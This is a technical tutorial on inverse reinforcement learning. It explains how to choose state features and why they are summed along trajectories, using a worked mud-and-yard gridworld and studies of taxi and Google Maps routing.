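# Choosing features for inverse reinforcement learning and adding them up along a trajectory

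## What features are and how inverse reinforcement learning uses them

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent values, represented as a reward, from its behaviour. A reward is a number scoring each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible.

Inverse reinforcement learning is useful mainly because many people can do a task well without being able to write down a score for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could specify the exact trade-off. They could, however, list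 the things that mattered, which are called features. Most of the field has built on this approach, in which the designer lists the features and the algorithm infers how much weight each one has.

### States, actions and returns

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. Transition probabilities give the probability of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Following a policy for a whole episode produces a trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

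The return of a trajectory is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's weight. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In the inverse problem, the observer has to find R from some of a demonstrator's trajectories. The observer also knows the states, the actions and, in the classic versions, the transition probabilities.

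For example, suppose a robot has to cross a yard made of two rows of five cells. It starts at the left end of the lower row, and its goal is the right end of that row. A wall between the rows leaves a gap only at each end, so a robot that never turns back has two possible routes. The short route runs along the lower row, through one dry cell and two muddy ones, into the goal. The long route goes up, along the five dry cells of the upper row, and down into the goal. The state is the cell where the robot stands, every move succeeds, and the episode ends at the goal.

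### Features, weights and counts

A state feature is a number computed from a state, or from a state and an action. We use two features for the yard. The first is 1 when a move takes the robot into a cell other than the goal, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the move takes it into a muddy cell, and 0 otherwise. Together they form the feature vector φ, which is (1, 0) for a move into a dry cell, (1, 1) for a move into mud and (0, 0) for the last move into the goal.

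Feature vectors used in practice are longer but often just as simple. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a 128 by 128 grid of cells into 64 square blocks and used one feature per block, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere. They defined features on states alone, but noted that features could also depend on actions without extra difficulty.

The central assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

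R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

with φ(s, a) in place of φ(s) where actions matter. The reward weights w are the unknowns. Abbeel and Ng kept every feature between 0 and 1 and required the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward within that size. This linear form is still the textbook one: Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, start their account of the subject from it.

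For the robot, let each step into a non-goal cell be worth −1 and let mud cost a further c, so that w = (−1, −c). Putting the linear reward into the definition of the return, and taking the weights outside the sum, gives

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) = w·[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w·f(τ).

The vector f(τ) holds the trajectory's feature counts. Each count is the sum of one state feature over every step, discounted if there is a discount factor. With γ = 1, the counts for the yard are undiscounted sums.

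| Route | Non-goal cells entered | Muddy cells entered | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 2 | −3 − 2c |
| Long | 5 | 0 | −5 |

If a policy or its environment involves chance, the policy can produce different trajectories. Its expected feature count, μ(π), is the average of f(τ) over the trajectories it produces. Much of the literature calls this the feature expectation. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the routes has an expected feature count of (4, 1). The expected return of any policy is w·μ(π), again by taking the weights outside the average. An observer who does not know the demonstrator's policy estimates its expected feature count by averaging the feature counts of the demonstrations. For example, nine long trips and one short one give an estimate of (4.8, 0.2).

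Once the features are fixed, a trajectory's feature counts are the only thing about it that can affect its return. Two policies with equal expected counts therefore have equal expected returns, whatever the weights are. All the later methods depend on this. If the demonstrator also dislikes passing close to the wall, neither count records how close a trajectory comes to it, so no choice of c can express that dislike.

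### Treating the demonstrator as optimal

Features and counts do not yet say anything about w. For that the observer needs an assumption linking what the demonstrator values to what it does, and the older of the two common ones is that it behaves optimally. Writing π* for the demonstrator's policy, optimality means

w·μ(π*) ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π.

Each alternative policy gives one linear inequality on the weights, and the yard has only one alternative to compare. If the robot takes the long route, this shows that −5 ≥ −3 − 2c, so c is at least 1 and avoiding two muddy cells was worth at least two extra steps. If it takes the short route, this shows that c is at most 1. These bounds also depend on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, taking the long route shows only that c is at least 0.81, because the extra steps come at the end of the route and are discounted more than the mud they avoid.

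Both c = 1 and c = 1,000 satisfy the inequality. This is typical, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and treated the size of that set as a key issue. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the rewards that fit, they used a heuristic, picking one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. A linear program can do this efficiently.

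Abbeel and Ng kept the idea of a margin but changed the goal. They set out to find a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, and gave up any promise of recovering that reward. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its expected feature count. It then looks for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Next it computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats. When the widest available margin falls below a tolerance ε it stops, and some mixture of the policies in the collection then has an expected count within ε of the expert's. Closeness in counts is enough, because for any true weights of length at most 1

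|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π*)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π*)‖ ≤ ε.

Abbeel and Ng showed that, for fixed tolerances, a number of demonstrations proportional to k log k is enough for the guarantee to hold, where k is the number of features. Doubling the number of features therefore slightly more than doubles the number of demonstrations in their bound. This is an upper bound, and a given problem may need far fewer.

Assuming optimality causes problems when demonstrators are slightly inconsistent. Suppose the robot takes the long route nine times and the short route once. If every trip was optimal, c must be at least 1 and at most 1, so it is exactly 1 and the robot is indifferent between the routes. One long trip and nine short ones would give the same answer, which cannot be right. Abbeel and Ng's method can still copy the behaviour by mixing the two routes in the proportion nine to one, but the observer learns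 nothing more about c from that proportion. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) give this kind of noise as a reason the field moved towards probabilistic models.

### Treating the demonstrator as probably good

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an extended abstract that preceded a full paper of 2008, started from a gap in the matching approach: many different distributions over trajectories have the same expected feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng had given no rule for choosing among them. Their rule was to take the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It matches the demonstrated counts and otherwise commits itself to as little as possible. In a deterministic environment,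 where each action has one certain outcome, the solution is

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all feasible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since w·f(τ) is the return, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. Equal returns mean equal probabilities, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. (Ziebart and his co-authors wrote the weights as costs, so their exponent has a minus sign.) The weights enter the derivation as the multipliers that enforce the matching of counts, one multiplier per feature.

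For the yard, with the two routes as the only trajectories, the formula reduces to

P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 2c)).

The robot takes the long route about 12% of the time at c = 0, half the time at c = 1 and about 88% of the time at c = 2. This probability rises gradually with c instead of jumping at a threshold as in the optimal model, so the proportion of long trips now gives information about c. For example, a proportion of nine in ten corresponds to c ≈ 2.1.

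In a larger problem nobody can solve for the weights by hand, and the usual method is to climb the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is w·f̄ − log Z(w), where f̄ is the average feature count in the demonstrations. Differentiating log Z(w) gives the model's own expected feature count, so the gradient is

∇L(w) = f̄ − E[f(τ)],

demonstrated counts minus expected counts. Take the nine long trips and one short one again and start from c = 1. The demonstrations average 0.2 muddy cells per trip and the model expects 1, so the gradient on the mud weight is −0.8. That pushes the weight −c down and the cost of mud up. With the step weight fixed at −1, the climb stops at c ≈ 2.1, where the model also expects 0.2. If all ten trips had taken the long route it would never stop: the model expects some mud at every finite c, the demonstrations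 contain none, and c grows without limit unless the designer adds a penalty or a bound.

Fixing the step weight at −1 is also a stronger assumption in the maximum-entropy model than it was under optimality. Doubling both weights doesn't change an optimal robot's choices, but it makes a maximum-entropy robot's choices more consistent, so the size of the weights determines how noisy the demonstrator is assumed to be.

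Where actions have random outcomes, the model needs its causal version, which maximises only the randomness in the agent's choices given the current state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories also rewards randomness in the environment and so favours risky actions. Gammelli and colleagues extend the trajectory formula to random environments by multiplying in the transition probabilities, which Gleave and Toyer warn against.

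The causal version keeps the gradient and changes how the algorithm computes the expected counts. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it gives every action a value Q and every state a value V:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, and V is a softened maximum of Q, slightly above the largest Q value. The modelled demonstrator picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Running this policy forward from the start gives the expected number of visits to each state, which determines its expected feature counts. The algorithm compares these with the demonstrated counts, adjusts the weights and repeats the process. In a deterministic environment with no discounting, this procedure reproduces the trajectory formula above. Economists had independently developed a similar model. Rawat and Rust describe the causal version as nearly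 identical to the dynamic discrete choice models of econometrics under a standard assumption about random shocks to preferences.

Route choice remains a popular application. Ziebart and colleagues described road segments by features such as road type and number of lanes, and fitted the weights to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 study by Barnes and others on Google Maps. It estimated 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

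## Choosing state features by hand

Ziebart and colleagues described taxi routes with 22 features, while the Google Maps model has 360 million parameters. Both models add up a reward over the road segments of a route. Much of the difference between them comes from what the designers chose to measure, and how finely, before fitting either model.

### What a feature depends on

The simplest features depend on the state alone. The yard's two features depend on moves, but a state-only version would work just as well. It would give each cell its own feature values and count the cell where the robot stands before each move. Both routes would include the start cell, so the step counts would rise from 3 and 5 to 4 and 6. The choice depends only on the difference between the routes, which would still be two steps and two muddy cells.

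A dislike of turning is harder to express. The robot's cell and its next move do not show whether it is turning, because that also depends on which side it entered the cell from. The designer has to add the robot's heading to the state, so ten cells can become as many as 40 states. A feature of state and action can then record a turn. Ziebart and colleagues' model of the roads around Pittsburgh needs no separate heading. Each state is a road segment and each action is a transition at an intersection, so a state and action together determine the angle of the turn. The model has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions.

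A feature can also depend on the whole transition, which consists of the state, the action and the next state. Including the next state makes a difference only when outcomes are random. Suppose an attempt to enter a muddy cell succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, on dry ground. A transition feature would be 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. A state-action feature fixed at the average, 0.8, gives each policy the same expected count as the transition feature. However, the designer has to change the 0.8 whenever the ground changes, but can use the transition feature in a new yard without changing it.

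A feature can depend only on what the observer recorded. Rawat and Rust point out that econometricians attribute the apparent randomness of people's choices to parts of the state that the person sees but the observer doesn't. For drivers, these include the conditions on the day. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the taxi data, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose routes for familiar trips under six conditions, including the morning rush hour and just after snow. On the trip the students knew best, six kept to one route in all conditions, eleven used two routes and four used three. Features computed only from the road network cannot explain why fifteen of the students switched routes.

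### How many situations share a feature

At one extreme, each state has its own indicator, a feature that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Ten indicators can express any reward on the yard's ten cells. Abbeel and Ng noted that with one feature for each state-action pair, an algorithm can learn any reward function. But unlike a weight on mud, which applies wherever there is mud, a weight on the third cell of the lower row is no help in a different yard.

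Cells that nobody visited are a problem even within the same yard. Ideally their weights would stay at their initial values, but maximum likelihood lowers them without limit. The demonstrated count for such a cell is 0 and the model's expected count is positive, so the gradient is always negative.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, used a six-by-six grid with four terrain indicators, exactly one of which was active in each cell. Their 20 demonstrations came from two simulated experts, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. Besides fitting terrain weights, their method searched for forbidden cells. Forbidding a cell amounts to giving it its own indicator with a weight of minus infinity. The method considered only cells that neither expert had visited, and forbade a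 cell if doing so raised the likelihood of the demonstrations by more than a threshold. It correctly forbade the water, but also several ordinary cells that were just not on the experts' routes. A single weight for all ordinary ground is much less prone to this error, because the experts can cross other cells of the same kind.

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment used 64 block features for 16,384 cells, which puts it between these extremes. At 95% confidence, their bound on the number of demonstrations would be over 400 times larger with one feature per cell. With the block features, their algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, and even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which blocks had non-zero rewards. An agent that copied the expert's action in states it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

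The features could represent the true reward exactly in this experiment, because Abbeel and Ng had generated it block by block, with about one block in ten having a non-zero value. If the true reward varies within blocks, the features cannot match it in every state. Abbeel and Ng showed that the learned policy can then fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to the largest error in the represented reward. Coarse features therefore limit which rewards the designer can express, although using fewer features makes the weights easier to identify.

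### Indicators, distances and interactions

Indicators work well for properties that are either present or absent. Distance is harder to represent, because a single distance feature makes every extra metre change the reward by the same amount, whereas an extra metre between cars matters a great deal to a driver when the gap is very small and hardly matters once it is large. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator therefore used ten indicators for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, measured in car lengths from −7 to +2. A distance of 0 meant a collision and had its own weight. Five more indicators recorded the car's lane, counting the ground on each side of the road as a lane.

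One of them then drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated each style from that single drive. In the style that avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the fitted weights were −0.077 for a collision, −0.044 for leaving the road on the left and +0.032 for the right lane. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. The signs of these weights make sense, although the theory does not guarantee that fitted weights will be intuitive.

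None of the fifteen features recorded lane changes, although Abbeel and Ng had listed not changing lanes too often among the things drivers care about. Cars in neighbouring lanes had no feature either, and the simulator held the speed constant. There was no true reward to measure the loss against, so Abbeel and Ng judged the imitation by eye and reported that it reproduced every style. They also compared feature counts. In the collision-seeking style, the driver was in a collision for about 12% of the time and the imitation for 13%, but the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the imitation 32%. This comparison covers only the listed features, so an imitation could have matched the driver on all fifteen while changing lanes ten times as often.

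Cutting a distance into bins makes the reward jump at each boundary. Radial basis functions are a smoother alternative. Each one has a centre c and fades with distance from it:

φ(s) = exp(−‖s − c‖² / 2σ²)

With a width σ of one cell, the feature is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one cell away and 0.14 two cells away. The designer spreads several centres over the map, and the weighted sum of their features forms a smooth surface. A very small σ turns each feature back into an indicator for a single cell, and a very large one makes the feature nearly constant. Choosing σ is therefore another way to choose how many situations share a feature.

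Some preferences depend on two properties at once. Suppose the robot takes the long route on two trips out of ten when empty and on eight out of ten when carrying a load. With only the step and mud features, and the step weight still fixed at −1, the maximum-entropy fit gives c = 1 and predicts the long route half the time in both cases. The designer can add an interaction feature that is 1 when the robot enters mud while carrying a load. The fit then gives a mud penalty of 0.31 for an empty robot and 1.39 more for a loaded one, and reproduces both proportions.

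Adding a plain "carrying a load" indicator instead reproduces them too, but for the wrong reason. The indicator is 1 throughout a loaded trip, so its weight can only change the reward for every loaded step by the same amount. The fitted weight is +1.39, which raises that reward from −1 to +0.39. Given dry routes of three and five cells, the model with the plain indicator predicts that a loaded robot takes the longer one 68% of the time, while the model with the interaction predicts 12%.

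The same is true of anything that stays constant during a trip, such as the season. Ziebart and colleagues left the time of day and the weather out of their taxi features. They hoped to add them later, and both of their examples are interactions: drivers who avoid a particular road only at rush hour, and drivers who avoid a steep road in winter.

### Scale

Measuring mud in different units should not change any conclusion about the robot, and under plain maximum likelihood it doesn't. In the earlier example of nine long trips and one short one, the fitted weight on mud had a size of about 2.1. If the mud feature is 10 for each muddy cell instead of 1, that size falls to 0.21 and every prediction stays the same.

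This stops being true once the designer penalises large weights, which is a common way to keep them finite. For example, suppose the fit maximises the average log-likelihood minus 0.1v², where v is the size of the mud weight. (A normal prior on the weight, centred at zero, has the same effect.)

| Feature value per muddy cell | Size of weight, no penalty | Size of weight, with penalty | Cost of one muddy cell, with penalty | Predicted long trips, with penalty |
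|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 14% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 90% |

The data and the penalty are identical in all three rows. A feature with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty prevents that. From the first row, the designer would conclude that mud has little effect on the robot's choices, even though the robot avoided mud nine times out of ten.

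A bound on the weights has a similar effect. Suppose the robot always takes the long route, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has so far found only the policy that takes the short one. The feature counts differ by (2, −2), and the weight vector of length 1 with the widest margin is (0.71, −0.71). The step weight is positive because the only evidence so far is that the robot chose the longer route. Multiplying the mud feature by 10 changes the difference to (2, −20) and the weights to about (0.10, −1.00). The penalty for a muddy cell, which was equal in size to the reward for a step, is now 100 times as large. Both weight vectors give the long route the higher reward in this yard, but a detour that added two steps, one of them into mud, would raise the total reward under the first and lower it under the second.

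Abbeel and Ng require every feature to lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the scale of indicators but not of distances. A designer who divides each distance by the largest one on the map will get different weights on a larger map. Ziebart and colleagues mixed units by counting both miles of each kind of road and numbers of turns. Their fitting procedure acted somewhat like a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, so using kilometres instead of miles could have changed their results slightly.

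Scale also makes weights hard to compare. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which recovered both features and weights in a gridworld, compared the recovered weights with the true ones only after removing differences of shift and scale. Ziebart and colleagues made their weights readable by converting them to seconds of driving, with interstate travel fixed at 65 miles per hour. In those units, each road segment had a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds in addition to its other penalties, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

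### Road attributes and individual roads

The 22 taxi features covered four characteristics. Road type, speed and number of lanes each had several categories, and a route's features were the miles it covered in each category. The fourth characteristic was the type of transition at each intersection (straight on, left, right, hard left or hard right). All roads in a category shared a weight. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* explains that the design uses attributes because their weights also apply to places where a driver has never been.

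Ziebart and colleagues tested the weights on 7,403 trips not used to fit them. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's route, by distance, on 53% of these trips. A model that always chose the fastest route did so on 43%. The features don't explain the whole gain, because a maximum-margin method trained on the same taxi trips reached only 47%. Ziebart and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy the model lost by leaving out the weather and the time of day.

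Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, had enough trips to try both features shared across roads and parameters for individual roads. The shared features included predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. One model was linear in these features, and another passed them through a neural network. A third model had a separate parameter for every link in the road graph, meaning every move from one road segment to the next. These parameters started at zero, and a penalty on their absolute values kept each one close to zero unless there was enough evidence in the trips to move it.

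Before fitting the worldwide model, Barnes and colleagues compared these rewards in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the share of trips on which the traveller took exactly the highest-reward route. For the four learned rewards, it shows results from their best fitting algorithm.

| Reward | Parameters in the worldwide version | Car trips matched | Two-wheeler trips matched |
|---|---|---|---|
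| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | not learned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear in shared features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on shared features | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One parameter per link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per link | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For car trips, replacing the linear form with a neural network added less than one percentage point, while the link parameters added almost four. These figures suggest that the shared list lacked information about particular roads, and that a more flexible function of the same list could not make up for this. But the link parameters alone gave the travellers' actual routes far lower probabilities than the linear model did, with an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7 against 3.9 (lower is better). Combining them with the neural network reduced this to 2.9.

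The largest link parameters often pointed to mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The hand-set penalties therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road anyway, and the fit gave it a large positive correction. A designer could read a correction like this as a sign that a shared feature is wrong or missing.

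Unlike link parameters, which each belong to one place, the shared features can transfer to another city, but the model usually loses accuracy. When Barnes and colleagues trained models in five cities and tested each one in the other four, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.4% to a loss of 9.1%. The worldwide system therefore fits a separate model in each region.

The worldwide model predicted the traveller's exact route on 49.6% of car trips, against 42.8% for travel time with penalties. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 16%. The model used fixed travel-time predictions that did not respond to live traffic, and it did not adapt to individual travellers. Barnes and colleagues suggest addressing both limitations in future work, but do not estimate how much either reduced accuracy.

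### A checklist for the yard

Abbeel and Ng left the automatic construction and selection of features as an open problem, and later methods do part of that work. A designer who writes the features by hand can check them before and after fitting:

1. Compute every feature's count on both routes. An indicator for the final move into the goal is 1 on each, so it cannot affect the choice and can go.
2. Check that the state contains what each feature needs. The cell is enough for mud, but a turn needs the heading and the interaction needs to know whether the robot has a load.
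3. Decide whether the weights have to work in another yard. If they do, use "muddy" and not "third cell of the lower row". Keep cell indicators for exceptions such as a hidden hole, and penalise their weights.
4. For anything that stays the same throughout a trip, decide which weight it should change and multiply it by that feature. Rain probably changes the cost of mud more than the cost of distance.
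5. If mud varies in depth, decide whether twice the depth is twice as bad. If not, use separate indicators for shallow and deep mud.
6. When the fit includes a penalty, a prior or a bound, multiply the mud feature by 10 and fit again. If the predicted share of long trips moves much, the units are affecting the answer.
7. Try the fitted weights on a yard with no mud and routes of three and five cells. A model that prefers the longer route probably has a feature in the wrong form.
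8. Write down what the features ignore, such as turns and closeness to the wall, and keep the list for when the robot does something the model did not predict.

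## Why features are summed along a trajectory

The model already assumes that the return is a sum of rewards and that each reward is a weighted sum of features, so the designer does not have to choose separately how to combine feature values along a trajectory. Because the weights are the same at every step, they can move outside the sum. The return is then w·f(τ), where f(τ) is the sum of the feature values along the trajectory, discounted if the rewards are. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that when a feature is an indicator and there is no discounting, its sum is the number of times the trajectory visits a state where the indicator is 1.

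The derivation needs both assumptions. The neural network in the Google Maps study computed rewards as a non-linear function of road features. The rewards along a route still added up, but the summed features no longer determined the total. A designer who combines features in some other way gives up the additive return, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose the designer divides the yard's counts by the number of moves to keep long trajectories from dominating. The short route has four moves and the long one six, so the averages are (0.75, 0.5) and (0.83, 0). This removes most of the penalty for a longer trip. With the step weight at −1, the model now prefers the long route whenever c is above about 0.17, whereas under the sum c had to exceed 1.

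### Matching counts limits the loss

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the additive return. If w has length at most 1, a gap of length 0.1 in expected counts lowers the return by at most 0.1, whatever the true weights are. The weights in the yard are longer than 1, so the bound is proportionally larger. If a demonstrator with c = 2.1 uses the long route 90% of the time and a learner uses it 85% of the time, their expected counts are (4.8, 0.2) and (4.7, 0.3), a gap of length 0.14. The weight vector (−1, −2.1) has length 2.3, so the learner can lose at most 0.33 per trip. It actually loses 0.11, because its slightly shorter trips partly offset the extra mud. The loss reaches the bound only when the learner's counts differ from the demonstrator's in exactly the opposite direction to the weight vector.

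### Computing without listing trajectories

The maximum-entropy model uses Z(w), a sum over every feasible trajectory. If the robot had to cross 20 copies of the yard in a row, each with two routes, there would be 1,048,576 trajectories. Z(w) can be computed without listing them because the return is a sum over steps. The exponential of the return is therefore a product with one factor per step, and trajectories with the same ending share the factors for that ending. For the 20 yards, Z(w) is the two-route sum for one yard raised to the 20th power.

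The same idea works on any map where the robot cannot go round in loops. Let β(s) be the sum of exp(remaining return) over all the ways to finish from state s. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere, in a deterministic environment with no discounting,

β(s) = Σₐ exp(w·φ(s, a)) β(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. For the yard with c = 2, the calculation runs backwards from the goal:

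1. In the last muddy cell, the only move left is into the goal, with reward 0, so β = 1.
2. One cell earlier, the next move enters mud and has reward −3, so β = exp(−3).
3. In the dry cell before that, another move into mud makes it exp(−6).
4. At the start, the short route contributes exp(−1) × exp(−6) = exp(−7). The five dry cells of the long route contribute exp(−5).

Adding the two contributions gives β(start) = 0.0077, which is Z. The long route's share is 0.0067/0.0077, or 88%, as the formula gave earlier. Taking logarithms turns this recursion into the one for V in the causal version. Ordinary planning has the same structure, with a maximum in place of the sum. The best way to finish from a cell does not depend on how the robot reached it, so the planner needs to compute it only once.

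With a discount factor, the same move adds less to the exponent if it comes later, so β has to depend on the step number as well as the state. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives recursions for this case and for demonstrations of different lengths. The running time of the basic version grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length. Padding the shorter demonstrations with a dummy state makes the growth linear. The padded version was about ten times faster on a 16-cell grid and about a hundred times faster on a 64-cell grid.

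Exact computation matters because the gradient is the difference between demonstrated and expected counts, so any error in the expected counts causes errors in the weights. Snoswell and colleagues showed that the algorithms Ziebart's group published in 2008 and 2010 compute those counts only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. On the 16-cell grid, where moves had random outcomes, they fitted weights to 50 demonstrations with each algorithm and measured how far the resulting policies fell short of the optimal one. The shortfall was 55 with exact counts, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with the 2010 one. They tested only one small environment, and Ziebart and colleagues had not rigorously derived their model for random moves.

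### What the counts keep and what they lose

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, w·f̄ − log Z(w), depends on the demonstrations only through their average feature count f̄. In a known deterministic environment with a fixed start, a learner that has f̄ can therefore fit the same weights without the trajectories. If the learner also uses a prior over the weights, it needs the number of demonstrations as well, to balance f̄ against the prior.

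Suppose the yard also has a middle route with four non-goal cells, one of them muddy. One robot takes the middle route twice. Another takes the short route once and the long route once. Both have an average count of (4, 1), and the maximum-entropy fit gives c = 1 for both, even though only the first robot repeated a route.

Random outcomes weaken this property in the causal version of the model. For each step, the log-likelihood then has an extra term equal to the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state actually reached. These differences average to zero over many trips, but in any one set of demonstrations they depend on which states the demonstrator happened to reach, which the counts do not record.

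Even in a deterministic environment, the counts don't record the order of events. For example, three routes of three cells each have the same counts if they differ only in where the dry cell comes.

| Order of cells | Mud count, no discounting | Mud count, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, mud, plain | 2 | 1.90 |
| Mud, plain, mud | 2 | 1.81 |
| Plain, mud, mud | 2 | 1.71 |

Without discounting, all three routes have the same feature counts and so the same return under every weight vector. A robot whose wheels clog after two muddy cells in a row would always choose mud, plain, mud. Fitting the weights cannot change the probability of one third that the model gives each route, so ten such choices in a row have a probability of about 1 in 59,000.

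Discounting gives the three routes different totals. If mud is bad, later mud is less bad, so plain, mud, mud ranks first, and the order reverses if mud is good. Mud, plain, mud is in the middle either way, so no weight on mud can rank it first. To represent the clogged wheels, the designer has to record in the state whether the previous cell was muddy. A new feature can then be 1 for a muddy cell that follows another. Its total is 0 for mud, plain, mud and 1 for the other two routes, so the weighted sum can now rank mud, plain, mud first. The designer can compute these totals only if the original recordings still exist, which is a good reason to keep them after computing f̄.

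### Estimating counts from few or incomplete demonstrations

The observer has to estimate the demonstrator's expected counts by averaging over a limited number of trips. A robot that takes the long route 90% of the time enters 0.2 muddy cells per trip on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Over ten trips, the standard error of the estimate is 0.19, almost as large as the expected count. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 36 trips.

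The weight is even less certain than the count. Nine long trips out of ten give c ≈ 2.1, and eight out of ten give c ≈ 1.7. There is also a 35% chance that all ten trips take the long route, in which case the fitted c grows without limit. Such an overestimate does little harm in this yard, since a learner with a huge c takes the long route every time, which a demonstrator with c = 2.1 would find acceptable. It would do harm in another yard, where the learner would take a detour of any length to avoid a single muddy cell.

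Snoswell and colleagues tested how accuracy changes with more data in three small simulated environments, repeating each experiment 50 times. In all three, the error fell as they added demonstrations. On the slippery 16-cell grid it levelled off above zero, because even optimal demonstrators reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes. The error went to zero when they kept only the successful episodes, but filtering this way is risky. The successful episodes no longer estimate the demonstrator's expected counts, and a route that often ends in failure will look better than it is.

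With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight in a discounted feature count, so a recording of 1,000 steps treated as one trajectory is about as useful as a single short demonstration. If the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state, the observer can cut the recording into pieces and average their counts. The model's trajectories must then start from the same states as the pieces. Neighbouring pieces are also not independent samples.

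Recordings that stop early cause a different error. For a feature between 0 and 1, the part of a discounted count that falls after T steps is at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). Keeping this below 0.1 takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 688 steps at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, there is no such limit. Suppose the yard recordings stop after three moves. The short route still has its full counts of (3, 2), but the long route has (3, 0) instead of (5, 0), so it looks as if the robot avoided the mud without making any extra moves. If we assume the robot behaves optimally, the shortened recording shows only that c is at least 0, while the complete one would have shown that c is at least 1.

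The backward recursion offers a way round this. The probability that a trip begins with a given stretch is

P(stretch) = exp(w·f(stretch)) β(s) / β(start),

where s is the cell in which the recording stops. For c = 2, the first three cells of the long route contribute exp(−3) and the ways to finish from there contribute exp(−2). The probability is again 88%, so the observer loses nothing from the early stop. The counts alone are no longer enough, though: the observer also needs the last cell.

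Snoswell and colleagues instead include in Z paths of every length up to that of the longest demonstration, even those that stop short of the goal. This suits recordings that can end anywhere, but it works badly for completed trips unless there is a reward for reaching the goal. With c = 2.1 and the yard's two features, the path that stays at the start has a return of 0. Its probability under the model is about one half, while the probability of reaching the goal is only about four in a thousand. The earlier checklist dropped the goal indicator because it was the same on both routes. Here it would differ between paths, so the designer must either restore it or restrict Z to trajectories that reach the goal.

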